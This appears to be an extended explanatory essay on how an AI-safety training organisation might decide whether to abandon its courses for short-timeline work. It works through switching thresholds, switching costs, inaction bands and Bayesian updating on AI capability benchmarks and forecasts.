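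Legislation often has deadlines like this. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *AI #123*. Anyone who wanted to influence the vote had to do so beforehand. But the dispute continued. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes how Trump tried to impose a similar ban by executive order in December, after Congress had refused to pass one. Before the staff count the whole loss from missing a deadline, they should ask whether the same question is likely to come up again.

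Long-horizon work also has deadlines. A candidate who misses an election usually has to wait years for another, and a course that closes just before its students finish may waste most of a year's teaching. If the organisation's current students finish in June, it would lose much less by closing the course in July than in May. When the early-switch loss is about to fall and the late-switch loss is growing slowly, waiting a few weeks makes sense even if the probability of short timelines is already above the threshold.

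### When the stakes are catastrophic

An AI catastrophe could kill everyone, so for some decisions the loss from switching too late is enormous and the threshold for switching is close to zero. Ord compares governments that plan around the timeline they prefer to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Making an evacuation plan loses little if the volcano doesn't erupt and could save the town if it does. If failing to prepare for an eruption does 100 times as much harm as preparing for one that never comes, the mayor should prepare whenever the chance of an eruption is above about 1%.

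The training organisation is in a different position, because its courses are also meant to prevent a catastrophe. Let C be the value of preventing one. Suppose that switching would cut the risk by a more than teaching would if timelines are short, and that teaching would cut it by b more than switching would if timelines are long. The late-switch loss is then aC and the early-switch loss is bC:

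Threshold = bC / (aC + bC) = b / (a + b)

C cancels out. If a is 0.003 percentage points and b is 0.002, the threshold is 0.40 whether C is the loss of a town or of all humanity. The size of the catastrophe would matter if it differed between timelines. If the future were worth 40% more on long timelines, the threshold would rise to about 0.48. That 40% is in the middle of Forethought's range for 2035 compared with 2027.

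Even when the stakes are catastrophic, the loss from switching too late is therefore much larger than the loss from switching too early only if the two errors differ in kind. This could happen if an early switch would waste some money while a late one would allow a preventable catastrophe. It could also happen if nearly all the danger came from short timelines, leaving little for teaching to prevent on long ones.

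Someone might still get a huge ratio by guessing one number. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, including 10–25% from Amodei and 99.99% from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher. People also disagree about what counts as a catastrophe. Hinton, whose own figure is 10–20%, says that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". If the staff had made the late-switch loss proportional to this chance and started from 10%, adopting Yampolskiy's figure would raise the loss from 60 to about 600 and cut the threshold from 0.40 to about 0.06. The organisation would probably close its courses because of one person's guess, having learned nothing about timelines or its own work.

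It is safer to work backwards from the probability. Switching is worthwhile if the late-switch loss is more than (1 − p) / p times the early-switch loss, so with an early-switch loss of 40 the staff can calculate how large the late-switch loss would have to be:

| Probability of short timelines | Late-switch loss needed to justify switching |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3,960 |
| 10% | 360 |
| 20% | 160 |
| 30% | 93 |
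| 40% | 60 |
| 50% | 40 |

Staff who put the probability at 20% only need to decide whether the late-switch loss is above 160 points, which is easier than estimating it exactly. At 1%, the loss would have to be nearly 50 times the 80 points that short-horizon work is worth if timelines are short to justify switching. Anyone who proposes closing the courses because the loss is that large should be able to explain which safety measure would do that much good and how 20 former teachers would get an AI company to use it.

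## Estimating what the switch itself costs

The threshold of 0.40 assumes that the training organisation could change its work overnight without losing anything. In practice, some teachers would leave, some funders would want their money back, and managers would spend months reorganising. The *switching cost* is the loss from the change itself, whichever timeline proves true. The staff need to estimate it in the same points as the payoff table to compare it with the losses of 40 and 60.

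### What to leave out

A switching cost must be a difference between two futures that start today, one in which the organisation closes its courses and one in which it keeps teaching. If the staff spent last year writing a new curriculum, that year is gone in both futures, so it should not count, however painful it is to shelve the work. Any good the curriculum could still do is already included in the payoff table's value for training.

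The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, faced this kind of choice in 2025. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme was about to award £18 million to one nonprofit for machine-learning research. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, it had already funded up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. ARIA cancelled the award close to the application deadline. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, a November 2025 interview, programme director David Dalrymple explained that AI models had improved faster than he expected. He thought many of the capabilities he wanted to fund would probably soon exist anyway, and that he would more likely than not reject every proposal.

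The money for the proposals could not be recovered, but ARIA could still spend the £18 million elsewhere. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, a new statement of the programme's aims from May 2026, reports that the £18 million went to tools for proving mathematically that software and other systems behave as intended. A funder loses little by moving money it hasn't yet promised to anyone. The cancellation may still have hurt ARIA, because teams that wrote proposals for nothing might be slower to apply again.

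The loss from being wrong doesn't belong in the switching cost either, because the losses of 40 and 60 already cover it. Learning time is easier to count twice by mistake. The staff already allowed for the months they would need to learn the new work when they valued it at 80 and 60, so they leave those months out of the switching cost.

### Listing the costs

The staff can find most of the remaining costs by answering five questions:

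1. Who would leave, and whom would the organisation have to hire?
2. Which grants pay only for the present work?
3. Which relationships would it lose, and which would it have to build?
4. How much working time would the change itself take up?
5. What would it cost to return?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000, has published enough about its own change of direction to serve as an example. It spent most of its history on technical research into making advanced AI safe. In January 2024 it announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research (MIRI, 2024). Its leaders had lost hope that researchers would solve the technical problem in time, and in 2023 the public and policymakers had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. Short timelines were therefore only part of the reason. In a poll that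 most of MIRI's researchers answered in autumn 2023, the median forecast for AGI was nine years away.

MIRI lost an entire research team in the change. Its Agent Foundations group, which worked on the theory behind safe AI, left at the end of June 2024 because MIRI's leaders doubted that this work would produce significant results soon enough. MIRI had considered giving the group a new focus, or hosting it as an independent project with its own restricted funding. Abram Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that the decision process, and later grant and job applications, had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. He still had no funding in August.

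Part of that cost fell on Demski and never appeared in MIRI's accounts. An organisation that wants to reduce risk should still count it. It should also consider what people do after they leave. The Agent Foundations researchers planned to continue independently, so the field didn't lose all their work. Likewise, a teacher who leaves the training organisation to teach AI safety at a university is a smaller loss than one who leaves the field.

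At the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) also worried about money, because it did not know how many of the funders who had supported its research would pay for communications and policy. It found out a year later, when it held its first fundraiser in six years. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the fundraiser raised $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching funds, against a target of $6 million. About 155 returning donors provided 62% of the donations, and 195 new donors provided the rest. Early in 2026, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave another $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million.

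So MIRI's funding survived the change, but few organisations can plan on a $10 million gift. The training organisation should count the risk of losing funding at its expected value. If closing the courses has a one-in-four chance of losing it grants worth 8 points, that adds 2 points to the switching cost.

The effect on relationships is harder to estimate, partly because an organisation's reputation follows it into new work. Leicht argues in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* that AI safety groups in politics cannot solve this by calling their subject "AI security", because policymakers will recognise the same people and remember which side they took in earlier disputes. He adds that the groups' structure, style and leaders' strengths suit persuading experts and officials, and would be difficult to adapt to winning public support. The training organisation would have a milder version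 of the problem. AI companies may know its staff only as teachers, and would want some evidence that they can build safety measures before using any of their work.

A budget may not show the time that a change takes. A member of MIRI's communications team said that much of its energy in 2024 had gone into "revving up", which included hiring, setting up new teams and moving to a larger office. Yet MIRI expected to spend $5.6 million that year, near the bottom of its 2019–2023 range of $5.4–7.7 million. Staff made the change in time they would otherwise have spent on other work. If it took a quarter of their effort, it used up about $1.4 million. The quarter is a guess, and MIRI doesn't seem to have published an estimate.

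MIRI had also spent much of 2021 and 2022 looking for a more promising plan, after deciding that its previous research push had largely failed. It needed that time because it had no good alternative ready. The training organisation already knows what it would switch to, so it can leave search time out of its estimate.

New work can also start slowly. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for cybersecurity projects under the revised programme, set the first start date as 1 September 2026, nine months after ARIA announced the change. The programme is due to end in late 2027. However, choosing projects takes months under any plan, so only the extra delay results from the switch.

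### Paying again to return

The economist Avinash Dixit, who studied when firms should enter and leave a market, observed that capital "rusts" when nobody uses it. A company that closes a copper mine can't count on the mine being ready to work when the copper price recovers. Machinery decays and skilled miners move away, so the company has to pay the cost of entry again. If idle mines didn't deteriorate, reopening them would be almost free, and closing them would be a much less serious decision.

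Teaching capacity also declines during a pause, and not only because teachers leave. Universities stop recommending the courses, and materials about AI go out of date faster than most. But some kinds of capacity can survive a pause. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, ran a headhunting programme that suggested candidates to organisations working on important problems. It paused the programme in January 2021 because early data suggested that career advising did more good for the money, and because it had too many programmes for its size. It restarted headhunting in 2023, partly because transformative AI seemed more likely to come soon, which made quick results more valuable.

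By the time the programme restarted, the network of people whose careers it knew had grown, according to 80,000 Hours' review (2025). Advising had continued in the meantime, which probably explains the growth. Since the restart, the programme has carried out 491 searches and learned of about 24 hires it had helped bring about. The review doesn't give the cost of the restart, but the network, which was the most important asset, had evidently not deteriorated, because the advising programme kept using it.

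The training organisation could try something similar by paying one person to stay in touch with former students and teachers. If this costs 1 point and would save 4 points on a later return, it is worth doing when the chance of returning is above 25%.

The staff put their costs together as follows, leaving out any such arrangement:

| Cost, in points | Closing the courses | Reopening them later |
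|---|---|---|
| Planning and reorganising | 2 | 2 |
| Replacing staff | 3 | 4 |
| Losing grants | 2 | 1 |
| Building new relationships | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 10 |

The total costs of closing and reopening the courses may differ, because hiring teachers accounts for more of the cost of reopening and lost grants matter more when closing. The staff also assume that each total is the same under short and long timelines. If it weren't, they could subtract a different cost from each column of the payoff table.

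### How size and speed change the cost

The 2 points for planning are a *fixed cost*, the same whether the organisation moves one person or all 20. The other 8 points are roughly *proportional* to the number of people it moves. Moving five people would therefore take 2 + 8 × 5/20 = 4 points. If the organisation moved everyone in four such steps and had to plan each step afresh, the total would be 16 points instead of 10.

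Other costs rise with speed. An organisation that has to hire ten engineers in a month will pay more for them, or accept weaker ones, than if it had a year. If moving twice as many people per month costs four times as much per month, the move takes half as long but costs twice as much in total. The staff's 10 points are for a move at an ordinary pace. Costs that rise with speed favour a gradual shift, while fixed costs favour a single large change.

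An organisation can also reduce the cost of switching by changing only the work that would take staff time away from the new priority. In March 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well, because it thought AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030. In 2024 it had about 37 full-time-equivalent staff and spent $10.4 million. According to *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), the change affected some programmes much more than others. 80,000 Hours almost stopped commissioning articles on other subjects, because they would leave writers less time for AI. It kept listing other jobs on its job board, though more selectively, because this took little effort away from finding AI jobs. It also left its old articles online.

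This was a fairly easy switch. The organisation had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, and its advisers already gave priority to people interested in AI. In a review six months after the switch, the organisation reported that staff had more energy and that the change had gone well internally. It also warned that the review was more positive than it would have been if it were longer.

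It acknowledged one drawback, that careers outside AI would receive less attention. This loss comes from doing less of the old work, so it belongs in a payoff table rather than among the switching costs.

### The gap between switching and switching back

With probability p of short timelines, switching to short-horizon work is better than teaching by 60p − 40(1 − p) points on average, which simplifies to 100p − 40. That advantage now has to exceed the 10 points that the change costs:

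100p − 40 > 10, so p > 0.50

Suppose the organisation has already switched and is thinking of reopening its courses. The advantage of teaching is 40 − 100p, and returning also costs 10:

40 − 100p > 10, so p < 0.30

Between 0.30 and 0.50, the organisation should keep its present strategy, whichever that is. This range is its *inaction band*. For any losses and costs, the two ends are:

Threshold for switching = (early-switch loss + cost of switching) / (early-switch loss + late-switch loss)

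Threshold for returning = (early-switch loss − cost of returning) / (early-switch loss + late-switch loss)

At a probability of 45%, for example, teaching is worth 64 points and short-horizon work 69, but switching in either direction loses 10 points. An organisation that is still teaching would get only 59 by switching, so it should keep teaching. An identical organisation that switched last year would get only 54 by returning to teaching, so it should continue its short-horizon work. The two organisations agree about timelines and about the value of each strategy, but they should do different things because they are already doing different work.

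The band also keeps the organisation from switching back and forth. If its probability rose from 35% to 45% and then fell back, a rule of switching at 40% would make it change strategy twice and lose 20 points in total. This reasoning doesn't depend on *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open while more may be learned, but uncertainty about later evidence widens the band further.

The longer the courses stay closed, the more it costs to reopen them, and this extends the band downwards. If reopening them would cost 20 points, the organisation should return only if the probability of short timelines fell below 0.20. At a cost of 40 points, reopening would not be worthwhile even if the staff were certain that timelines were long.

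In early 2026, 80,000 Hours came to think AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, and it replaced "by 2030" with "within the next decade" in its explanation of the new strategy. But AI was still at the centre of its strategy in May (80,000 Hours, 2026). This fits an inaction band, since the organisation had said in 2025 that it would have a "reasonably high threshold" for changing its approach again. It may also simply have judged that AGI in the early 2030s was soon enough to justify the same work.

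Staff who dislike a proposed change can overstate what it would cost. If the teachers put the cost of closing their courses at 30 points instead of 10, the threshold for switching would rise from 0.50 to 0.70, and they could keep teaching while believing that timelines were probably short. They should estimate the cost item by item before anyone calculates the threshold, and ask someone whose job doesn't depend on the answer to check the list.

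## Turning capability evidence into a probability

Suppose the training organisation's staff put the probability of short timelines at 0.40, the middle of their inaction band, and a new model then does something they had expected to be years away. They should keep teaching unless this raises their estimate above 0.50. The size of the increase should depend on how much more likely the result was if timelines are short than if they are long.

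### Likelihood ratios

The staff judge that a jump of this kind would appear 80% of the time if timelines are short and 20% of the time if they are long. The *likelihood ratio* is one figure divided by the other, 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. It multiplies the odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

Odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

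A probability of 0.40 corresponds to odds of 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67. Multiplying by 4 gives odds of 2.67, or a probability of 2.67 / 3.67 = 0.73. If the staff had looked for the jump and not found it, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, and their probability would have fallen to 0.14.

An impressive result can have a likelihood ratio of 1, if it was equally likely on short and long timelines. A record score can even be evidence for longer timelines, if short ones would probably have produced a higher score. Something like this happened in August 2025 with METR's *time horizon*, the length of software task (measured in human working time) that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) explained that very fast progress that year might have meant a horizon of 8 hours by August. GPT-5, released that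 month, reached about 2 hours 17 minutes. The horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with about 185 days in 2024, so progress had sped up, but by much less than the fast scenario implied.

### Signals that share a source

If a second jump appears and is independent of the first, the staff multiply the odds by 4 again, which raises them to 10.67 and the probability to 0.91. The two jumps are independent if, on a given timeline, seeing one doesn't make the other more likely. If the second jump only repeats the information in the first, its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.73.

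Many pairs of signals are partly dependent. Suppose the second signal copies the first half the time and is independent otherwise. After the first has appeared, the second will appear 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90% of the time if timelines are short, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60% of the time if they are long. Its likelihood ratio is only 1.5, so the two signals together raise the staff's probability of short timelines to 0.80.

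AI news reports often repeat the same evidence in this way. After METR updated its time horizons on 20 November, Newsroom America relayed MIT Technology Review's account, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relayed The Information's. Someone who read both articles had seen only one piece of evidence. This repetition can be harder to notice in forecasts. Lifland and colleagues moved their dates largely because of METR's assessment of Anthropic, so staff who update on the assessment and then again on the new forecasts are counting much of the same evidence twice.

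### How precise are METR's time horizons?

To estimate a horizon, METR gives a model a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how often it succeeds. METR then fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time each task takes a human expert. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. According to the November figures that Faisal relays, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

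Such estimates have wide margins of error. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Much of this uncertainty is *sampling error*, which comes from which tasks happen to be in the test. METR had only about 230 tasks, few of them long, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR's David Rein stressed how noisy the estimate was.

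The estimate also depends on how someone analyses the results. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) tried several reasonable alternatives:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Treat every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to 9 |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | Opus 4.6 falls from 11 h 59 min to 7 h 11 min |
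| Fit a different curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Cap task lengths at 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower for leading models, but anywhere from 0 to 60% |

Better results on short tasks can lower the horizon, which seems odd. METR fits a curve in which a strong model almost never fails a very easy task. When a strong model does fail a few, the fitted curve becomes flatter and falls to 50% at a longer task length.

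METR has also changed its method several times. It introduced a larger set of tasks in January 2026, although METR (2026) found that the long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days. On 3 March it corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. In May it added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and the November update added much longer tasks. If the staff compare figures from before and after a revision, they may mistake a change in the measurement for a change in AI.

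For timelines, though, an error in the length of the time horizon matters less than an error in its growth rate. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in human completion times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress.

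The shape of the growth is harder to determine. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates a doubling time of about 4.3 months if growth is exponential. The main difficulty is that a steady trend and an accelerating one can fit the same past data and give very different dates. The scale may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

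### Adapted setups, full marks and missing results

In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test on which leading models scored under 1% when it launched in March. ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified the score, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), but the run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3%, below the 79% that Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

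The gap of almost 30 points comes from the setup, so staff who hear the lower score first and the higher one later have not seen AI improve. They should compare models using the standard setup. The result from the adapted setup may be a better guide to what a company can do with its own model, since a company automating its research would adapt the setup too.

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, has the opposite problem, because scores can barely rise any further. The best score was about 5% in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier *saturated*. Even a far better model could now gain at most 2.4 points, so the staff will learn almost nothing from the next score.

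Published results are also selected. Suppose an AI company runs five independent tests and announces only that one of them showed a jump. If each test has an 80% chance of showing a jump on short timelines and a 20% chance on long ones, the chance of at least one jump is over 99% if timelines are short, but still 67% if they are long. The likelihood ratio falls from 4 for a single test to about 1.5, so the staff should raise their probability of short timelines from 0.40 to about 0.50 rather than to 0.73. They need to know how many tests the company ran, which a press release may leave out.

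METR publishes a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR is confident in its estimate, which removes some of this bias. But METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. After the May update, the list still had no estimate for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

The redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic are harder to allow for. Anthropic said they were meant to protect information that could speed up other developers. Such evidence might well favour short timelines, but it would be risky to update on the redactions alone. METR saw the redacted evidence and was free to share its overall conclusions about risk, so outsiders can give weight to its judgement, but less than if they could check it.

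### From a score to a date

Even a perfectly measured score describes only what a model can do on a test. To use it as evidence about timelines, the staff have to ask how surprising that score would be if transformative AI were more than four years away.

A high score on ARC-AGI-3 within a year would not be very surprising even if timelines are long. Scores on the previous version rose from 3% for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025 to 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, so models may soon do well on a new reasoning test whether or not AI is about to transform the world. If the staff think a high score within a year had a 90% chance on short timelines and a 75% chance on long ones, the likelihood ratio is 1.2, which raises their probability of short timelines from 0.40 to only 0.44. Those percentages are guesses, but the second is unlikely to be very low.

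The 97.6% score on FrontierMath is evidence of extraordinary mathematical ability. Companities can train models on mathematics by rewarding answers that a computer confirms are correct, but this is much harder for work such as choosing a research direction. If timelines turn out to be long, one likely reason is that AI kept improving at checkable work and stalled at everything else, and we would see the same score in that case. The rise in scores was fast enough to be some evidence for short timelines, but it is probably weaker evidence than its size suggests.

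Time horizons are more relevant to the question, because software work is a large part of AI research. But METR's tasks are more self-contained than most jobs and have clearer criteria for success, and METR compares models with someone new to a project rather than an experienced team member. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) adds that most human projects lasting months involve collaboration, which none of its tasks did. So it would be hard to say what an AI with a three-year horizon could do.

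Results from real work are less impressive. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch tried six models on its own staff's tasks, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

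If horizons on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, a gap of that size would amount to a lag of only about a year and a half, which would not by itself rule out short timelines. Naam's more important finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the lag will keep growing. Four months is a short period for judging a growth rate, so this is a reason to watch the internal figures closely rather than to dismiss the benchmarks.

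METR's assessment of Anthropic bears more directly on the date, because it measured whether AI was already speeding up the development of AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much AI would have to help researchers for overall progress to double:

1. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, they have to improve two to three times as fast.
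2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays on its old path, labour has to rise by the square of that speed-up, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining it takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much as before.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI speeds them up about 12 times, which roughly matches. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concludes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The result depends on each assumption, and squaring magnifies any error. For example, a speed-up of 1.5 times in the second step would require only 2.25 times the labour.

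The staff would still be right to update more on this evidence than on either benchmark. If timelines are long, the feedback loop between AI and AI research probably stays weak or stops early, so a measured doubling of the pace is less likely. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Erdil could reply that a loop can double the pace once and then stop, which the assessment doesn't rule out.

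### Detecting a change of pace

METR's estimate of the speed-up has a wide range, and progress varies from year to year, so it is hard to tell quickly whether a faster pace is a lasting change or a lucky run. Statisticians call the problem of spotting a lasting change as early as possible *quickest change detection*. They first studied it for uses such as noticing that a factory machine has gone out of adjustment.

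The mathematician Albert Shiryaev found a rule for updating the probability that a change has already happened. Let p be the current probability, ρ the chance that the change happens in any one period if it hasn't happened yet, and L the likelihood ratio of the newest observation. The rule has two steps:

q = p + (1 − p)ρ

New p = qL / (qL + 1 − q)

The first step allows for a change since the last observation, and the second is Bayes' rule. Suppose the staff check for signs of faster progress every three months, start at p = 0 and set ρ at 0.05. If a signal with a likelihood ratio of 4 appears in three successive quarters, p rises to 0.17, then 0.52, then 0.83. If the signal doesn't appear in the third quarter, p falls from 0.52 to 0.23 instead.

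This p is the probability that progress has sped up, not the probability of short timelines. If the staff would put short timelines at 70% knowing that progress had sped up and at 20% knowing that it hadn't, then with a p of 0.83 their probability of short timelines is about 0.6.

Weaker signals take far longer to detect. In *Quickest Change Detection*, Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) simulated a series of random numbers with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. At step 500 the mean rose by 0.1, too little to see on a graph. Shiryaev's probability that the change had happened stayed near zero until then and rose afterwards, passing a threshold of 0.8 at about step 1,000. Detection took around 500 observations because each one after the change added, on average, only 0.1² / 2 = 0.005 to the logarithm of the odds, which multiplies the odds by about 1.005. A shift ten times as large would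 add 100 times as much to the logarithm.

A lower threshold would have caught the change sooner, but with more false alarms. *Quickest Change-Point Detection* (Polunchenko, Sokolov and Du, 2013) describes this tradeoff between being "trigger-happy" and being too wary. With a threshold of 0.8, the chance that an alarm is false is at most 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.99 cuts this to at most 1%, but the simulated change could take hundreds more observations to detect. Shiryaev proved that no other rule has a shorter average delay for the same chance of a false alarm.

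The proof assumes that the distributions of observations before and after the change are known, but nobody knows what benchmark scores look like on the way to transformative AI. It also assumes that the process is stable until the change, but AI capabilities were already growing exponentially. The staff would therefore have to look for a change in the growth rate, using tests that keep saturating and methods that keep changing.

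The observations are also not independent. METR's original method treats attempts at tasks as independent, an assumption that Nguyen and Fithian call "certainly wrong", though they add that the fitted curves may still be sound. Successive models from one company share data and techniques, so two good results in a row may have a single cause. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe versions of the theory for dependent observations, but using them requires specifying how each observation depends on the earlier ones.

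The staff can still use the rule's structure if they choose cautious likelihood ratios. With a ratio of 2 instead of 4, three signals in a row raise p only to 0.44. Major models arrive every few months, so there is no time to collect 500 observations. The staff could detect only a large change, such as a doubling of the pace, soon enough to matter.

### What a steady drift suggests

A forecaster is *calibrated* if things they call 40% likely happen 40% of the time. Calibrated forecasters who use all their evidence can't expect their next update to raise or lower their probability on average. If they did, they should already have changed it.

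The staff can check this with their own figures. At a probability of 0.40, the chance that the signal appears is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. Their expected probability after looking for it is therefore:

0.44 × 0.73 + 0.56 × 0.14 = 0.40

A downward move is more likely than an upward one, at 56% to 44%, but the upward move is larger, and the expected probability remains 0.40. This makes the sequence of probabilities a *martingale*, meaning that its expected next value, given everything so far, is its present value. Evidence can still be useful, because the staff may make a better decision at 0.73 or 0.14 than at 0.40.

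It applies only to a fixed claim, such as "transformative AI will arrive by December 2030". The probability of arrival "within the next four years" can rise predictably as the expected date approaches. A median date can also drift without the forecaster making any error. Someone who gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving in each year, if it hasn't arrived already, always has a median about seven years away, so the median moves a year later with each year that passes without it. The staff should write down a date and track the probability of arrival before it.

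A long drift in the probability of a fixed claim is more suspicious. Veeravalli and Banerjee state an inequality, due to Kolmogorov, under which the chance that a calibrated probability ever reaches some higher level is at most the starting probability divided by that level. Someone who starts at 5% should reach 50% at most one time in ten. A forecaster who exceeds this limit across many separate questions is probably starting too low or giving each new piece of evidence too little weight.

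Cotra's forecasts of AI capabilities may be biased toward underestimating progress. In January 2026 she expected the longest time horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. An estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 came out weeks later, and by March she thought her forecast was much too low, hence the "again" in her title. METR's November update reports a time horizon of a working week, or roughly 40 hours, though METR measured it with different tasks. A result at that level wouldn't show bias by itself, since she gave it about a one in five chance. Several misses in the same direction would be stronger evidence, but less strong than their number suggests if they all came from underestimating one trend.

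A forecaster who overreacts by treating repeated news as independent evidence will move their probability too far and then have to move it back. The staff can look for both underreaction and overreaction if they record their probability and the likelihood ratio behind each update. After several rises in a row, they should ask whether they expect another next quarter and, if so, raise their probability now.

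## Deciding whether to wait for more evidence

At a 40% probability of short timelines, teaching and short-horizon work are each worth 68 points, so the training organisation's staff have no reason to prefer either based on payoffs alone. More evidence could help them choose. The *value of information* is the expected improvement in a decision from seeing evidence before making it, and the staff can calculate it before any evidence arrives.

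### Perfect and imperfect information

Suppose someone could tell the staff for certain whether timelines are short. There is a 40% chance that the answer would be "short", in which case they would choose the work worth 80 points, and a 60% chance that it would be "long", in which case they would teach and get 100:

0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 100 = 92

That is 24 points more than the 68 they expect without the answer. This difference is their *value of perfect information*, the most that any evidence about timelines can be worth to them.

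Real evidence leaves some doubt, so its value is lower. The staff's usual signal is a jump in capabilities that appears 80% of the time if timelines are short and 20% of the time if they are long. Its value takes three steps to work out:

1. The signal appears with probability 0.44 and raises the probability of short timelines to 0.727. Short-horizon work is then worth 74.5 points and training 41.8, so the staff should choose short-horizon work.
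2. The signal fails to appear with probability 0.56, and the probability of short timelines falls to 0.143. Training is then worth 88.6 points and short-horizon work 62.9, so they should teach.
3. On average they get 0.44 × 74.5 + 0.56 × 88.6 = 82.4 points.

The gain over 68 is 14.4 points, which is the signal's *value of imperfect information*. This is 60% of the gain the staff would get from certainty, even though the signal would often mislead them.

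### Subtracting the switching cost and the delay

So far the staff could adopt either strategy for free. In fact they are already teaching, and they pay 10 points if they switch. They would do so only when the signal appears, which happens 44% of the time:

14.4 − 0.44 × 10 = 10.0

Evidence also takes time to arrive. Suppose the signal comes in a year, and that changing strategy a year late loses a quarter of the benefit of changing. This is the *delay loss*. A quarter is a reasonable starting figure, because a year is a quarter of the four years that count as short. When the signal appears, short-horizon work is better than training by 74.5 − 41.8 = 32.7 points, and a year's delay cuts that to 24.5. The staff then pay 10 points to switch, which leaves 14.5:

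0.44 × 14.5 = 6.4

The delay loss here applies to the whole benefit of changing, including the harm a mistaken switch would do, since the courses stay open for an extra year. A less forgiving assumption gives a very different answer. If short-horizon work could matter only during the next 24 months, waiting a year would halve the 60 points that switching could gain if timelines are short. If the early-switch loss stayed at 40, the signal would be worth:

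0.44 × (0.727 × 30 − 0.273 × 40 − 10) = 0.4

The same evidence is worth 10.0 points today and between 0.4 and 6.4 points in a year, depending on how fast the opportunity closes.

At 40%, the staff lose nothing by waiting, because they are inside the inaction band and should keep teaching anyway. The 6.4 points are what the staff gain by checking the evidence next year and being ready to act on it, compared with teaching whatever it shows. If all 20 people contribute equally, each one's work is worth 3.4 points, so it could make sense to take one person off teaching to get a signal this good. But METR and others publish much of the evidence for free, and one former teacher probably wouldn't add much to it.

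### Evidence that cannot change the decision

A signal is worth nothing if the staff would do the same thing whether or not it appeared. After a year's delay, switching is worthwhile only if

0.75 × (100p − 40) > 10, so p > 0.533

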